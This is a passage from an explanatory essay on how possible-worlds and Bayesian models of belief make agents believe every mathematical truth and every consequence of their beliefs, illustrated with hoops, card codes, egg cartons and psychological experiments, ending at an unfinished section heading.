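# Explicit and Implicit Mathematical Omniscience in Models of Belief

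## What are explicit and implicit mathematical omniscience?

In the standard models of belief used by philosophers, logicians and economists, every agent is mathematically omniscient, though no real person is. A real person can measure a hoop, find that it is 10 cm across, and have no idea how long a ribbon must be to go round it. In these models, anyone who believes that the hoop is 10 cm across also believes that it is 10π cm round, or roughly 31.4 cm. Nor can anyone in these models be ignorant of a theorem or make a mistake in a sum.

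Explicit mathematical omniscience is believing every mathematical truth. Implicit mathematical omniscience is having beliefs about the world that include all their mathematical consequences, as a belief about a hoop's diameter would include one about its circumference. Both properties follow in a few lines from how the models represent belief, without being added as separate assumptions.

### Worlds, propositions and belief states

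A possible world is a complete way things could be. The actual world is one, and another is just like it except that the hoop is 11 cm across. The logic of knowledge and belief took its modern form in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Jaakko Hintikka was the first to explicitly treat possible worlds as the alternatives that an agent's information leaves open, in a 1962 book.

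In the encyclopedia's example, Zoe wonders whether there is a hen in the yard and whether there is a dog. If nothing else matters, there are four worlds: w1 has both animals, w2 only the hen, w3 only the dog, and w4 neither. A proposition is the set of worlds in which a statement is true, so "there is a hen in the yard" is the set {w1, w2} and "there is a dog in the yard" is {w1, w3}. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds therefore express the same proposition, however different their wording, and this causes most of the problems in modeling mathematical belief.

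Zoe cannot see the yard, but she can hear the hen clucking, and the dog never barks. Two worlds remain open to her, w1 and w2. These make up her belief state, B: the set of worlds compatible with everything she believes. (The encyclopedia tells the story about knowledge. For belief the construction is the same, except that B may leave out the actual world, so that an agent can believe something false.) Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, state the rule that connects belief states with single beliefs:

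An agent with belief state B believes P if and only if B ⊆ P.

An agent believes whatever is true in every world that her beliefs leave open. Zoe's beliefs leave open w1 and w2. She believes that there is a hen, because that proposition is the set {w1, w2}, which contains both worlds. She believes neither that there is a dog nor that there isn't, because w1 has one and w2 doesn't. She also believes that the yard contains at least one animal, because that proposition is the set {w1, w2, w3}, which also contains both worlds.

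Zoe may never have put that last belief into words. Defenders of the model count it as an advantage that the model attributes such beliefs. As Kipper and colleagues point out, a driver who swerves to avoid a moose surely believes that the moose is larger than a golf ball, although he has never thought about it. Someone who comes to believe that her keys are on the table will often stop believing, with no further effort, that they are in her pocket. The model gets these results without the extra machinery that a model listing beliefs one by one would need.

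P entails Q when Q is true in every possible world where P is true, that is, when P ⊆ Q. An agent believes P when B lies inside P. If P lies inside Q, then B lies inside Q too, so an agent who believes P automatically believes everything that P entails. This principle is called closure. The classical model is the possible-worlds model with this rule, together with its Bayesian counterpart below.

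### Why every agent believes every mathematical truth

Let W be the set of all possible worlds and let M be any mathematical truth, for instance that 5,801 is prime.

1. Mathematical truths are necessary: there is no way things could be in which 5,801 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. So M is true in every world, and M = W.
2. Whatever worlds an agent's belief state contains, they are among the possible worlds. So B ⊆ W.
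3. Therefore B ⊆ M, and the agent believes M.

These three lines do not depend on the agent's schooling, intelligence or interests, so the conclusion holds for a number theorist and for a child who cannot yet count. It also holds for conjectures that nobody has settled. Either the conjecture or its negation is true in every world, so everybody already believes whichever one is true.

The first line relies on the assumption that mathematics could not have been otherwise, which most of the parties to this debate share. Given this assumption, all mathematical truths, including "2 + 2 = 4", "5,801 is prime" and Fermat's Last Theorem, are true in every possible world, so they express the same proposition. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, calls it "the one necessarily true proposition". On this picture, someone who has learned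 one theorem learns nothing new from a second.

Mathematical error is as much a problem for the model as mathematical ignorance. A false equation such as 7 × 8 = 54 is true in no world, so it expresses the empty set. To believe it, an agent would need a belief state that lies inside the empty set and so contains no worlds. That belief state lies inside every proposition, so the agent would believe everything. A pupil who sincerely writes 7 × 8 = 54 must therefore either believe every proposition or not really believe the equation, and neither is a sensible description of a child who has made a multiplication mistake.

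The difficulty also arises in work that is not about belief as such. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) starts from a standard theory of explanation that uses causal models to describe an agent's epistemic state. The agent knows a fact if it has probability 1 in that state. Mathematical facts hold in all causal models, so the agent knows them all, and under the standard theory they can never be part of an explanation. Yet "Why is 4373 the sum of two squares?" is a reasonable question. A mathematician would answer that 4373 is prime and leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and that every such prime is a sum of two squares. The theory cannot count this answer as an explanation, because the agent already knows everything in it.

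### From the diameter to the circumference

The second derivation starts from a belief about the world. We assume that the hoop is a perfect circle and that space is flat (more on flatness below). Let D be the set of worlds in which the hoop's diameter is 10 cm, and C the set of worlds in which its circumference is 10π cm.

1. In every world under consideration, a circle's circumference is π times its diameter.
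2. So every world in D is also in C, and every world in C is also in D. The two sets have the same members, and D = C.
3. The agent believes that the diameter is 10 cm: B ⊆ D.
4. Therefore B ⊆ C, and the agent believes that the circumference is 10π cm.

In the model, "the diameter is 10 cm" and "the circumference is 10π cm" express the same proposition, so believing one is believing the other. The agent does not multiply by π, even instantly, because there is no second belief to derive.

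Other consequences are weaker than the belief they come from. For example, a 30 cm ribbon is too short to go round the hoop in every world in D, but also in many worlds outside D, such as those where the hoop is 12 cm across. This proposition is therefore larger than D, but the agent still believes it, by closure. Kipper and colleagues have a similar case in which Chip believes that the security code on his debit card is 107. Since 107 is prime in every world, Chip must also believe that his code is prime. He must also believe that his code is the 28th prime number, because that is true in exactly the worlds where his code is 107. Yet few people who know their card's code could say where it comes in the list of primes, if it is prime at all.

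In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek shows that the classical model cannot include even a modest closure principle without also implying full closure. The least demanding principle with any content is that whoever believes a conjunction believes each of its halves, which hardly anyone would dispute. Someone who thinks that tigers and zebras are striped, for example, thinks that tigers are striped. Now suppose that P entails Q. Then the worlds where P is true are exactly the worlds where P and Q are both true, so "P" and "P and Q" are the same proposition. An agent who believes P therefore believes "P and Q", and by the conjunction principle she also believes Q, as full closure requires. For instance, the belief that the hoop is 10 cm across is the same as the belief that it is 10 cm across and a 30 cm ribbon will not reach around it. The problem comes from the premise that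 propositions true in the same worlds are the same thing to believe, which Hoek calls Intensionality. Any account that models belief with sets of worlds is committed to this premise.

Robert Stalnaker, one of the model's main defenders, holds that believing P is partly a matter of being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires in a world where P and one's other beliefs are true. The other part is being in a state that, under normal conditions, carries the information that P. Soysal argues that closure follows from this account too, once propositions are sets of worlds, so it is not just an artefact of the set notation. Suppose the person with the scissors wants a ribbon that just meets at the ends. The worlds where the hoop is 10 cm across are the same worlds where it is 10π cm round, so the same cuts would satisfy her under either description, and any state that carries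 one piece of information carries the other. So if she has the belief about the diameter, she is disposed to cut at about 31.4 cm. In fact she has no idea where to cut. Taken literally, the account then implies that she does not believe the hoop is 10 cm across, even though she has just measured it, will say "10 cm" to anybody who asks, and would pick out the right box to keep it in.

Terminology varies between writers. Soysal uses "mathematical omniscience" for belief in every mathematical truth and has a separate name for closure. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* uses "the problem of logical omniscience" only for belief in necessary truths, and "problem of deduction" for belief in whatever one's beliefs entail. Many others use "logical omniscience" for believing all logical truths and all consequences of one's beliefs, which covers both explicit and implicit mathematical omniscience.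 "Implicit belief" also has an older, different meaning, due to the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who used it in 1984 for whatever follows from an agent's actual beliefs, whether or not the agent believes it.

### The same results for credences

Belief as described so far is all or nothing, but people are often unsure. Bayesian models replace belief with credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A Bayesian model based on possible worlds assigns each world a weight, with more weight on worlds the agent considers more likely, and the weights add up to 1. The agent's credence in a proposition P, written Cr(P), is the total weight of the worlds in P.

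- A mathematical truth contains every world, so it collects the whole total: Cr(M) = 1.
- If P entails Q, then Q contains all the worlds in P and perhaps some more. Cr(Q) is Cr(P) plus whatever falls on the extra worlds, so Cr(Q) ≥ Cr(P).
- If P and Q are true in the same worlds, the same total falls on both: Cr(P) = Cr(Q).

Now suppose the person with the hoop has only an imprecise ruler. She has credence 0.2 that the hoop is 9 cm across, 0.5 that it is 10 cm and 0.3 that it is 11 cm. These fix her credences in the three possible circumferences, even if she has never heard of π.

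| Diameter | Circumference | Credence in either |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cm | 9π cm, about 28.3 cm | 0.2 |
| 10 cm | 10π cm, about 31.4 cm | 0.5 |
| 11 cm | 11π cm, about 34.6 cm | 0.3 |

Her expected circumference is 0.2 × 9π + 0.5 × 10π + 0.3 × 11π = 10.1π cm, about 31.7 cm. Her credence that a 32 cm ribbon will reach is 0.7, since it reaches in the first two cases and falls short in the third. A real person with the same three credences about the diameter might well give the ribbon a 0.5 chance of reaching. By Bayesian standards, that person is incoherent, just like someone who gives a coin a 0.7 chance of heads and a 0.5 chance of tails. Moving from belief to credence allows for doubt about the hoop's size, but not about how its circumference depends on its diameter.

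A proof or a calculation cannot help such an agent either. When a Bayesian learns M, her new credence in P is Cr(P and M) / Cr(M), where Cr is her old credence. If M is a mathematical truth, it is true in every world, so "P and M" is the same set of worlds as P, and Cr(M) is 1. Her credence in P therefore stays the same. Hoek observes that buying a calculator makes sense only for someone who falls short of this ideal, and that an ideally rational agent would know how to solve a Rubik's cube as soon as she saw how it was scrambled.

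*Embedded Agency* (2019), which deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about, states the general point: "A Bayesian knows the consequences of all of its beliefs." Uncertainty about those consequences is called logical uncertainty. The classical model represents the person with the ribbon as having no logical uncertainty, although she does.

The forum post *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* suggests that probability theory may require little of this omniscience. It grants that a Bayesian must give probability 1 to tautologies, but leaves open which sentences count as tautologies. Perhaps the only ones are sentences like "S or not S", which are true because of how "or" and "not" work. The post notes that one can play poker by the rules of probability without being certain of Fermat's theorem.

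This is partly right, because the axioms of probability do not mention circles. Someone who assigns probabilities to sentences could give "the diameter is 10 cm" 0.5 and "the circumference is 10π cm" 0.1 without breaking any axiom. But she would have to spread her credence over cases in which a perfectly circular hoop in flat space is 10 cm across and, say, 40 cm round, and no one counts those as possible worlds. So the mathematical omniscience of the Bayesian model comes from the worlds that the probabilities range over. A reformer could start by adding other worlds, but would still have to decide which ones to include. If measuring the diameter had no bearing at all on the agent's credences about the circumference, she would be too ignorant to resemble a person who has been to school.

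### Flat space, and a box of eggs

The circle example assumes that space is flat. That a circle's circumference is π times its diameter is a theorem of Euclidean geometry, the geometry of flat space, and it fails in other geometries. On the surface of a globe, for example, the equator is a circle whose diameter, measured along the surface, runs from one side over the pole to the other. That path is half the length of the equator, so the ratio of circumference to diameter is 2. Whether physical space is flat is a question for physics, and according to general relativity, matter curves it. There are therefore possible worlds in which a hoop 10 cm across is not 10π cm around, so D and C are different sets when all possible worlds are included.

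The theorem that the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter in a Euclidean plane is π is true in every world, whether or not space is curved there, so explicit omniscience still covers it. But whether the theorem applies to hoops varies from world to world.

One repair is to restrict the worlds to those with flat space, as in the derivation and the table of credences. Another is to keep all the worlds and suppose that the agent also believes F, the proposition that space is flat. Then B lies inside both D and F, and every world in both D and F is in C, so the agent believes C by closure on her beliefs in D and F together. Both repairs give her the same belief about the ribbon, but only the first makes D and C the same proposition.

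*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an example in which two agents look at a geometric diagram and recognise every side and angle in it. The question is whether they know a further proposition about the diagram. The facts of geometry that lead to this proposition are theorems of a geometric theory, not truths of logic, so the paper similarly adds the assumption that both agents implicitly know them. It then describes how the conclusion can still be unavailable to one of the agents.

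Arithmetic needs no such assumption. In Hoek's example, Joe believes that a box contains exactly thirteen cartons of eggs, with a dozen eggs in each. Thirteen times twelve is 156 in every possible world, whatever the shape of space, so every world in which the box contains thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs is one in which those cartons hold 156 eggs. By closure, Joe believes that there are 156 eggs. He must also believe that four people could share them equally, that five could not, and that nobody could lay them all out in a square. Yet Joe might not have bothered to multiply, and Hoek sees nothing irrational in that.

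Hoek gives two other failures of closure besides Joe's, neither of which has much to do with mathematics. Emma thinks that her car keys are nowhere in the house, but she has not considered the second drawer of the cabinet by the front door, so it seems wrong to say that she believes they are not in there. In an example from Stalnaker, King William believed that he could avoid war with France, but he did not believe that he could avoid nuclear war with France, because he, like everyone in his day, had no concept of nuclear war.

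Joe may have no such excuse. He knows what 156 is, and he may be staring at the box and wondering how many eggs are in it. Kipper and colleagues make the same point about Chip, who can understand what a prime number is and ask himself whether his code is one, yet still not believe that it is. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a corresponding experience in chess. Someone explains to a player how the opponent can force checkmate. The player already knew every fact in the explanation, including where the bishop stood and where it could go, but had not put them together.

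## Are these one problem or two, and what must a better account explain?

Explicit and implicit omniscience are distinct problems, although they occur together in the classical model and have a common source there. Deriving implicit omniscience from explicit omniscience requires an extra principle about reasoning, and real people can have something close to one form while lacking the other.

### How each form leads to the other

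Closure plus any belief gives explicit omniscience. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining. A mathematical truth is true in every world, so it is true in every world where it is raining, which means that "it is raining" entails it. By closure, the agent believes it. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, calls it absurd that someone who knows the axioms of Peano Arithmetic, a standard list of basic principles about the whole numbers, should know all its theorems. With closure over possible worlds, she doesn't even need the axioms, because any belief she has entails every theorem.

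Getting from explicit to implicit omniscience takes more steps than the reverse. Suppose Chip correctly believes that his card code is 107, and he believes every mathematical truth, including that 107 is prime. Neither belief is itself a belief that his code is prime. He also needs to believe the conditional "if my code is 107, then my code is prime" and to apply modus ponens, the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". If P entails Q, then "if P then Q" is true in every world. So if explicit omniscience covers conditionals of this kind, then together with modus ponens it gives Chip every consequence of every belief he has. If it covers only pure mathematics, he must first apply the theorem that 107 is prime to his card code, and people can fail to do that too.

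The circle example needs neither step, because "the hoop is 10 cm across" and "the hoop is 10π cm round" are true in the same worlds in flat space, and the principle that equivalent propositions are believed together is enough by itself. The same principle gives explicit omniscience as soon as the agent believes one trivial necessary truth, such as "every hen is a hen". All necessary truths are equivalent, so whoever knows any of them knows them all, as Soysal notes in *Possible Worlds Semantics and Algorithmic Knowledge of Mathematics*. But equivalence alone doesn't get from Chip's belief that his code is 107 to the belief that it is prime, since his code is prime in many worlds where it is not 107.

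Kipper and colleagues classify belief in necessary truths and closure under equivalence as special cases of closure under entailment. A theory that gives up full closure may therefore still have either special case. Eliminating explicit omniscience may also leave closure in place. On the metalinguistic view, for example, a person who is ignorant of a theorem is really ignorant of what a sentence expresses. Soysal defends this view but grants that it still ascribes too much mathematical knowledge as long as belief is closed under entailment.

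One can also construct agents with only one of the two forms. An agent could believe every theorem and have the usual beliefs about hoops and cards, but be unable to combine her beliefs. She would be explicitly omniscient but unable to work out where to cut the ribbon. Another agent could believe every consequence of her beliefs that is true in some worlds and false in others, but have no beliefs about necessary truths. She would always cut the ribbon correctly, yet have no opinion on whether 107 is prime. So there are two problems, which the classical model fails to distinguish because it represents every belief as a set of worlds.

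### The pupil and the haberdasher

Less extreme versions of these agents are easy to imagine. A pupil can recite in a test that the circumference of a circle is π times its diameter, but when she wants a ribbon to go around a hoop 10 cm across, she guesses that twice the width will be plenty and cuts it at 20 cm. A haberdasher who left school early cuts ribbon for hoops all day and is never more than a few millimetres out, but she has no idea what to answer if asked whether the ratio of circumference to diameter is the same for all circles, or whether it is a fraction.

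The pupil uses the formula on paper and would correct a classmate who got it wrong, so her failure to use it elsewhere is not enough to show that she lacks the belief. Whether the haberdasher believes the theorem without having the words for it depends on how she gets her lengths. She may lay the hoop along the ribbon three times and add a bit, which is at least a general method. Or she may have learned a chart with one length for each size in the shop, in which case she wouldn't know what length to cut for a size that isn't on it.

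Kipper and colleagues draw a similar contrast in arithmetic. Most people who believe that 294 is divisible by 6 also believe that it is divisible by 2, because the usual test for 6 includes the test for 2. Someone who had memorised all the multiples of 6 up to 294 might believe that it is divisible by 6 but not believe that it is divisible by 2. So a person's other beliefs can depend on how she reaches her answers, and two people who agree about 294 may differ in what they believe about nearby numbers.

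### Four test cases

Four examples separate the principles at work, and a proposed replacement for the classical model can pass on some and fail on others.

| Case | What the agent believes | What the classical model adds | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pure truth | Anything, or nothing in particular | 107 is prime | It is true in every world |
| An equivalent restatement | The hoop is 10 cm across | The hoop is 10π cm round | The two are true in the same worlds |
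| A one-way consequence | Chip's code is 107 | Chip's code is prime | The first entails the second |
| A conclusion from many premises | The position on the board, and how the pieces move | This move allows checkmate in two | The premises entail it together |

The last case is the overlooked checkmate in Schwarz's *Logical omniscience*. A bishop move leaves the player two replies, each of which allows a different mate. Since the player already knew all the separate facts, Schwarz attributes the oversight to "access, not ignorance". Unlike the other three cases, this one involves the principle that an agent who believes several things separately believes them all together. The principle holds automatically in the classical model, since a belief state that lies inside each of several propositions also lies inside their overlap. A theory that gives up this principle may explain the chess case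 well without explaining the hoop case.

Schwarz also warns against misdescribing the evidence. We observe people saying that they don't know the twelfth digit of pi, or that they think it more likely to be above 3 than below. We see them make a stupid move, or complain about their change when they have miscounted it. We don't observe that they have a credence below 1 in a necessary truth, because "credence" is a theoretical term.

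### How far to trust judgements about who believes what

All four cases rely partly on readers' judgements about what other people believe, and experiments in Bio and Khemlani's *Naïve epistemics* give a reason to treat such judgements with care. Participants read short stories about a scavenger hunt. In one, Taylor is in the study and cannot get into the locked library. Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear", and the story adds that there is a globe there. Participants had to say what, if anything, followed. It follows only that the password is "pear", but many participants answered that Taylor knows the password, although nothing in the story indicates that Taylor knows about the globe. Bio and Khemlani call this an omniscience error.

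Participants built their own sentence by clicking on words and phrases, or clicked "nothing follows". They were not given a ready-made conclusion to accept or reject, because that could have suggested the mistake. In the basic version, each person solved 16 problems, half with "know" and half with "believe". In half of the problems, the agent was in the same room as the object. Later versions were meant to eliminate the error.

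| Experiment | People analysed | What was different | Omniscience errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 54 | Basic version | 44% |
| 1b | 43 | Other verbs in the story, so that nobody could simply copy them | 50% |
| 1c | 43 | "You discover that" before the fact about the object | 39% |
| 1d | 45 | An explicit statement that the agent does not know this fact | 27% |
| 1e | 55 | The same, with a question about what "you" or the agent can conclude | 17% |
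| 2 | 55 | Typed answers to the basic version | 13% |

The higher figures overstate the problem. The scoring counted every answer that attributed knowledge or belief to the agent, even when the agent was in an open room with the globe, where that attribution is sensible. In Experiment 1a the rate was 54% when the room was open and 33% when it was locked. Phrases like "knows that" on the screen may also have prompted participants to use them, and the fall to 13% with typed answers suggests that they did. But in Experiments 1d and 1e the story stated that the agent lacked the crucial fact, and more than half of the participants in each still made the error at least once.

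Participants credited Taylor with the consequences of Taylor's knowledge combined with a fact that only the participants had. This is not quite closure, which would involve only the consequences of what Taylor knew. A reader who has just learned that 107 is prime could easily make a similar error, attributing that knowledge to Chip and finding it natural that he should believe his code is prime. If this bias extends to mathematics, which the experiments did not test, it makes closure look more plausible than it is. The judgement that Chip may well not believe his code is prime is safer because it goes against the bias. Defenders of the classical model like to cite cases in which it seems obvious that someone "must" believe a thing he has never thought about, and those judgements are more doubtful.

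### Some consequences are closer than others

A better account must explain which consequences of their beliefs people believe and which they miss. If Amy thinks that 31 October will be a warm, cloudy Tuesday, she thinks that it will be warm. We rely on such inferences when we explain what people do. Hoek adopts the standard of minimal rationality, which the philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed in 1986. A minimally rational agent generally sees the direct consequences of her beliefs, though not the remote ones. Her beliefs may be inconsistent, but not blatantly so. She reliably makes straightforward inferences when she needs to, and becomes less reliable as an inference gets harder and takes more time and attention.

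"Direct" has to be defined fairly strictly. If it covered every easy inference, an agent who believed all the direct consequences of her beliefs would also believe the direct consequences of those, and so on. Since a long chain of easy steps can reach a very remote theorem, minimal rationality would then amount to omniscience. Hoek avoids this by counting only inferences that take no effort at all, since any number of them together still takes no effort. Cherniak's plausible candidate for the easiest inference is the one from a conjunction to one of its conjuncts.

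This is the source of Hoek's puzzle about closure. When equivalents are one belief, this free step already takes an agent to everything that her beliefs entail, however remote. There are three ways out:

- accept full closure, and with it both forms of omniscience;
- deny that whoever believes a conjunction believes its halves;
- deny that equivalent propositions are always believed together.

Accepting full closure abandons Cherniak's project. Denying the step to the halves keeps the project in name only, since if that inference isn't direct, probably none is. Hoek takes the remaining way out, which means giving up the idea that a belief is just a set of worlds. That makes room for a line between direct and remote consequences without showing where it runs. Does "B or A" follow directly from "A or B"? A theorist who models beliefs as sentences can answer either way. And "it's evening" follows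 at once from "it's 8:30 pm" for anyone who can tell the time, though the two sentences have no grammatical form in common. (Hoek draws his own line by asking which questions a belief answers.)

Beyond the direct consequences there is a long scale of difficulty. Filling in an easy Sudoku is harder than applying a general rule to a single instance, and proving Fermat's Last Theorem from the axioms of arithmetic was harder than almost anything. The classical model has no room for such a scale. Hoek shows that if equivalents count as the same, every valid argument is a repetition of parts of its premises. Take two premises, A and B, that together entail C:

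1. A is true in the same worlds as "A, and also (A or C)". Likewise, B is true in the same worlds as "B, and also (B or C)".
2. Keep only the parts in brackets and join them: "(A or C) and (B or C)".
3. This is true wherever C is true, and also wherever A and B are both true. But C is true there anyway. So the joined statement is true in exactly the same worlds as C.

With more premises the recipe is the same. Harder theorems don't always need more joins between premises, so the joining doesn't explain the extra effort they take. Hoek uses a version of the usual axioms for arithmetic that has nine axioms, so any conclusion from all of them takes eight joins. That is enough to get the result that the order of multiplication makes no difference, which a child can grasp, and also Fermat's Last Theorem. It would also be enough to get Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the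 sum of two primes, if it is true. Mathematicians have been trying to prove that conjecture for nearly three centuries.

Difficulty also doesn't depend simply on the number of premises or the size of the answer. Suppose Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? Hoek reports a survey by the psychologists Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich in which 86% of people answered that one cannot tell. The answer is yes, because if Kate is married, Jack is looking at a married person, and if she is unmarried, she is looking at George. The only missing step is to consider these two cases separately. Kipper and colleagues estimate that specifying a chess position takes about 133 bits of information, while a single bit settles whether there is a forced checkmate. A competent player can easily take in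 the position but may not have nearly enough time to work out that single bit. Schwarz adds that a typical player can combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight.

### Mistakes as well as gaps

So far the agents have mostly failed to believe something true. People also believe mathematical falsehoods, and a theory that only removes beliefs from the classical agent cannot explain this. In *Going Round in Circles*, Hamami and Amalric studied a mistake that many adults make about circles. They gave people in the United States four facts about two points and two circles, such as that point A is inside one circle and on the other. Participants had to say which further relation necessarily followed, or that none did. The researchers provided no diagrams, but participants could draw their own and take as long as they liked.

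After exclusions, mainly of people who rushed or did badly on the valid inferences, 123 participants remained. They were right 78.1% of the time on the valid inferences, but only 35.4% of the time on the 18 problems where nothing followed about how the two circles were related. On the worst of these, fewer than 10% were right, though picking one of the five answers at random would have given 20%. This is strong evidence of error rather than ignorance, because the correct answer was "none of the above", which someone who merely saw no conclusion would have chosen. In one typical problem, people concluded that the circles must intersect. The circles do still intersect wherever one slides them, but if one shrinks, it can fit entirely inside the other. Hamami and Amalric's later experiments supported the explanation that people imagine sliding the circles and seldom think of resizing them.

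A participant who concludes that any two circles meeting the description must intersect believes something that isn't true in any possible world. The classical model implies that she believes everything, but she otherwise reasons quite well about circles.

Gaps can also lead to inconsistency in ordinary life. In another of Hoek's examples, Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but he hasn't connected the two. His diary shows nothing for Wednesday evening, so he comes to believe that he is free. His beliefs are now inconsistent, but there is nothing odd about him. It would be very odd if he believed, in a single thought, that he was both free and not free on Wednesday. Cherniak wanted a theory of rationality to let us infer from the beliefs a person has which ones she lacks. If someone thinks that she left her keys in the car, for example,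 we expect her not to look for them in her pocket. A theory has to allow for inconsistencies like Joe's and still support expectations like this one.

### Why deleting closure is not enough

Deduction gives a person no new information about the world, since whatever she deduces was already implicit in what she accepted. Parikh traces the resulting puzzle to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates suggests that we learn nothing from deduction. But people can do things after a deduction that they couldn't do before. Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. For example, 57 is 5 × 10 + 7, which is 5 × 9 + (5 + 7). The first part is a multiple of 3, so 57 leaves the same remainder as 5 + 7 when divided by 3. That sum is 12, which is divisible by 3, so 57 is too. His daughter already knew each of these facts, but the explanation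 gave her a way to test any number.

Hoek (2022) proves in *Questions in Action* that a theory can't accommodate this just by dropping the closure principle and saying that the girl doesn't believe the rule until she has worked it out. Closure comes back through the usual account of how beliefs guide action, on which believing P means being disposed to act on P in general. To make this precise, Hoek says that option *a* dominates option *b* given P when *a* has the better outcome in every world where P is true. According to the classical belief-action principle, whoever believes P is disposed to avoid any option that another option dominates given P, whatever the choice is about.

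Now let P entail Q, and suppose that *a* dominates *b* given Q.

1. In every world where Q is true, *a* has a better outcome than *b*.
2. Every world where P is true is a world where Q is true.
3. So in every world where P is true, *a* has a better outcome than *b*.
4. An agent who believes P therefore avoids *b*, whether or not she believes Q.

This agent behaves exactly as if she believed Q. The proof does not assume that beliefs are closed, or even that they are sets of worlds. They could be stored in the head as sentences, pictures or anything else. As long as they guide action in this general way, a person who knows the hoop's width will cut the ribbon correctly.

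Hoek imagines Mandy, a criminology student in Arizona. When someone asks her how many murders there were in Michigan last year, she guesses around 150. When the questioner mentions Detroit, she exclaims that Detroit alone had over 200, so Michigan's number must be much higher. She evidently knew about Detroit all along. Suppose we say that at first she believed that Detroit, in Michigan, had over 200 murders but did not believe that Michigan had over 200. In every world where her belief about Detroit is true, "around 200" is closer to the truth than "around 150", so that belief by itself should have kept her from answering "around 150".

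The Mandy example is based on a real experiment, which Hoek takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. One group of students at the University of Arizona estimated the yearly number of murders in Detroit, and another estimated the number in Michigan. The median guesses were 200 for the city and 100 for the state that contains it. Since no student answered both questions, the medians don't prove that any single student had conflicting beliefs, and some may not have known which state Detroit is in. But if the groups were otherwise alike, the most likely explanation is that many people asked about Michigan failed to use what they knew about Detroit.

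Adding a bet extends the proof to conclusions drawn from several beliefs. The man with the eggs believes that his box holds thirteen cartons and that each carton holds a dozen. The box has no room for more than thirteen. A customer wants 150 eggs. The man gains 10 if he fills the order, loses 5 if he accepts it and falls short, and gets 0 if he turns it down. Suppose he turns it down, as someone who hasn't multiplied 13 by 12 might. Someone then offers him a bet on which he gains 1 if there are thirteen cartons and loses 6 if there are fewer. The table gives the results in worlds where each carton holds a dozen.

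| | Thirteen cartons (156 eggs) | Fewer cartons (at most 144 eggs) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn down the order, take the bet | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Accept the order, refuse the bet | 10 + 0 = 10 | −5 + 0 = −5 |

Given his belief that there are thirteen cartons, taking the bet dominates refusing it, so he should take it. But given his belief that each carton holds a dozen, the lower row dominates the upper one, so he should not end up in the upper row. Once he has turned the order down, he cannot act on both beliefs. An agent who always acts on both therefore accepts the order, as he would if he had done the multiplication. This part of the proof requires the principle to cover pairs of choices as well as single ones, which a critic could object to. That objection would apply to the eggs and the chess player, but not to the hoop, Chip or Mandy, where one belief is enough.

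Hoek has shown only that classical agents act as if their beliefs were closed. To conclude that their beliefs are closed, he uses what he calls the Duck Principle, which says that if someone has all the dispositions that go with a belief, and has them because of her beliefs, then she has that belief. One can reject this principle and insist that Mandy never believed anything about Michigan. But that description of her mind still doesn't fit her behaviour, because she did not act as if Michigan had over 200 murders.

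The remaining option is to change the link between belief and action. Some philosophers, among them Donald Davidson, hold that a belief shows itself in behaviour only now and then. That would accommodate Mandy's case, but also nearly any other behaviour. If someone eats beans every day because she thinks they keep her healthy, the explanation works only if the belief guides her every day. We also infer that a man calmly drinking his tea doesn't think it is poisoned, and we couldn't safely infer this if people often failed to act on their beliefs.

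Hoek's better evidence for a change in the link comes from failures that involve hardly any deduction. Juliet comes home to a note about a missed call, but only the last four digits of the telephone number, 6300, are legible. She recognises the number as Romeo's and goes to see him. He isn't in, so she finds a phone booth, dials the first six digits of his number, and cannot remember the last four. She could use the information that Romeo's number ends in 6300 when she read the note, but not when she tried to call him. Her belief did not come and go, because all evening she could have recognised those digits but not recalled them. Anyone who knew this could have predicted what happened both at home and in the booth.

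## Is omniscience a harmless idealisation?

Nobody who uses the classical model thinks that Mandy or Juliet is omniscient. Its users usually defend it as an idealisation, like ignoring friction in physics. Stalnaker pointed out in 1991 that this defence can mean two things. The model may describe ideal agents, who believe things in the ordinary sense but see everything that follows from their beliefs, or it may describe ordinary agents, who "believe" things in a technical sense that covers far more than they could tell anyone.

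The woman who has measured her hoop doesn't know where to cut the ribbon. If the model describes ideal agents, the claim that she believes the hoop is 10π cm round is false, though it would be true of an ideal version of her. If the model uses "believe" in a technical sense, the claim is true, but it doesn't imply that she can cut the ribbon to the right length.

### Belief in a technical sense

Hintikka considered the technical sense in his 1962 book. According to *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015), he suggested that the symbol usually read as "the agent knows that" could instead mean "it follows from what the agent knows that", although he did not favour this reading. *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) adopts the reading for belief and calls it "implicit belief". It proposes a different logic for explicit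 beliefs, the ones the agent actually holds. Chip then explicitly believes that his card code is 107 and implicitly believes that it is prime. He also implicitly believes every theorem, which is no longer surprising, because it means only that the theorems follow from what he believes.

Levesque wanted a logic for knowledge bases, the stores of information that computer programs consult. Anyone who builds one has good reason to ask what its contents imply, whether or not the program can retrieve those implications.

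The technical sense does no harm as long as nobody uses it to explain behaviour. The woman with the hoop and the haberdasher who cuts ribbon all day have the same implicit beliefs about a hoop 10 cm across, but only the haberdasher cuts in the right place. We have to explain this difference with the logic of explicit belief. Klassen and colleagues argue that even one kind of explicit belief may not be enough, because the effort an agent puts into a problem depends on the situation. So Levesque's proposal keeps the classical model as an account of what follows from a person's information, but the original problem still has to be solved in the logic of explicit belief.

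### Losing money on 107

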